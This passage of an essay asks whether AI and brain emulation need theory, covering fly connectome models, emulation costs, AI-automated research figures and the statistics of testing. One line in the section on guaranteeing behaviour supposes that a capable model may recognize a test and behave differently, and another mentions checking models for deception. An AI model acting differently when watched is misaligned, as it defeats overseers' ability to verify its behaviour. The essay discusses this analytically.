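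Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to make up for some missing measurements. They took the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and used gradient descent to adjust the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is strong evidence that wiring contains much of the necessary information. The training also required knowing that this part of the brain detects motion, and nobody could state the purpose of most of the human cortex precisely enough to train a model of it that way.

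According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating larger brains would require researchers to record the activity of neurons, map their connections, and build models that run in a simulated body. The report puts the cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost about $7 billion, and a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Storage is another obstacle. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, so images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

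Cheaper scanning would solve only part of the problem, because images of dead tissue don't show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience. Deciding which of these details matter requires a theory of neurons, though Cannon could fairly answer that it doesn't require a theory of thought.

### Letting machines do the trying

AI systems could also speed up the trial and error that engineers have relied on so far. AlphaEvolve does this for single algorithms, and AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next models. Most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves.

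Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. It notes that its own models made these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, says the company now has an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

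If machines were replacing researchers' understanding, we might expect progress to accelerate sharply. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a fraction *f* of the work suddenly takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *f*).

If machines did 26% of the work in no time, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.35. Doubling the pace would require half of the work to take no time. This calculation assumes that the 26% measures time and that the tasks happen one after another, neither of which is certain. But it shows that machines can take over a large share of the work before the overall pace changes much.

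An independent test found that AI agents had more trouble with judgment than with programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the models are improving quickly.

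Trial and error also needs a fast, accurate way to score each attempt. Nobody can train thousands of full-sized models to find the best one, so developers test ideas on small models and use scaling laws to guess which improvements will hold in larger ones. Automation makes the small tests easier to run, but the guess still depends on scaling laws that somebody had to discover. Machines may discover such regularities too, in which case AI would still depend on understanding, though not necessarily human understanding.

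### Building a system and guaranteeing what it does

Allen, Rahimi and LeCun mostly argued about whether people can build something that works. Predicting how it will behave in situations nobody has tried is a separate problem, and the case for needing a theory is much stronger there.

Suppose a system passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can be reasonably confident only that the system fails less than 0.03% of the time. If people use it a billion times, that rate still allows 300,000 failures. Showing by tests alone that it fails at most once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

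Even this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet later. They may not be, because the world changes, users look for weaknesses, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently. The engineer needs a reason to think untested cases resemble the tested ones before drawing conclusions about them, and a theory can supply that reason. The Wrights could predict a glider's lift from a wing a few inches long because they knew which quantities mattered.

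Cryptography has the same history. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the subject before Claude Shannon and the founders of modern cryptography to alchemy. People without a theory invented ciphers that worked for centuries, in the sense that the intended reader could decode them, but they couldn't tell whether an enemy could too. Many people considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. In the 1940s, Shannon proved that one kind of cipher is perfectly secure if its random key is as long as the message and is never reused.

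Simon and colleagues give safety as one of their three reasons for wanting a theory, since a technology that nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. They hope theory could test assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. If that idea is wrong for some concepts, a researcher checking a model for deception could miss it.

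People can get some assurance about a model without understanding it. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it, but only where somebody can state exactly what counts as correct. An operator can keep a system away from bank accounts and power stations, but isolation makes the system less useful. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects on many patients. Such experience is reassuring because the next patient's body works much like the last one's, whereas a new model can differ from its predecessor in ways that its developers discover only after training it.

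We also trust one another without a theory of the brain, based on long experience of people, who share most of their biology and can do only limited harm alone. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of machine that runs in thousands of copies, all of which may make the same mistake.
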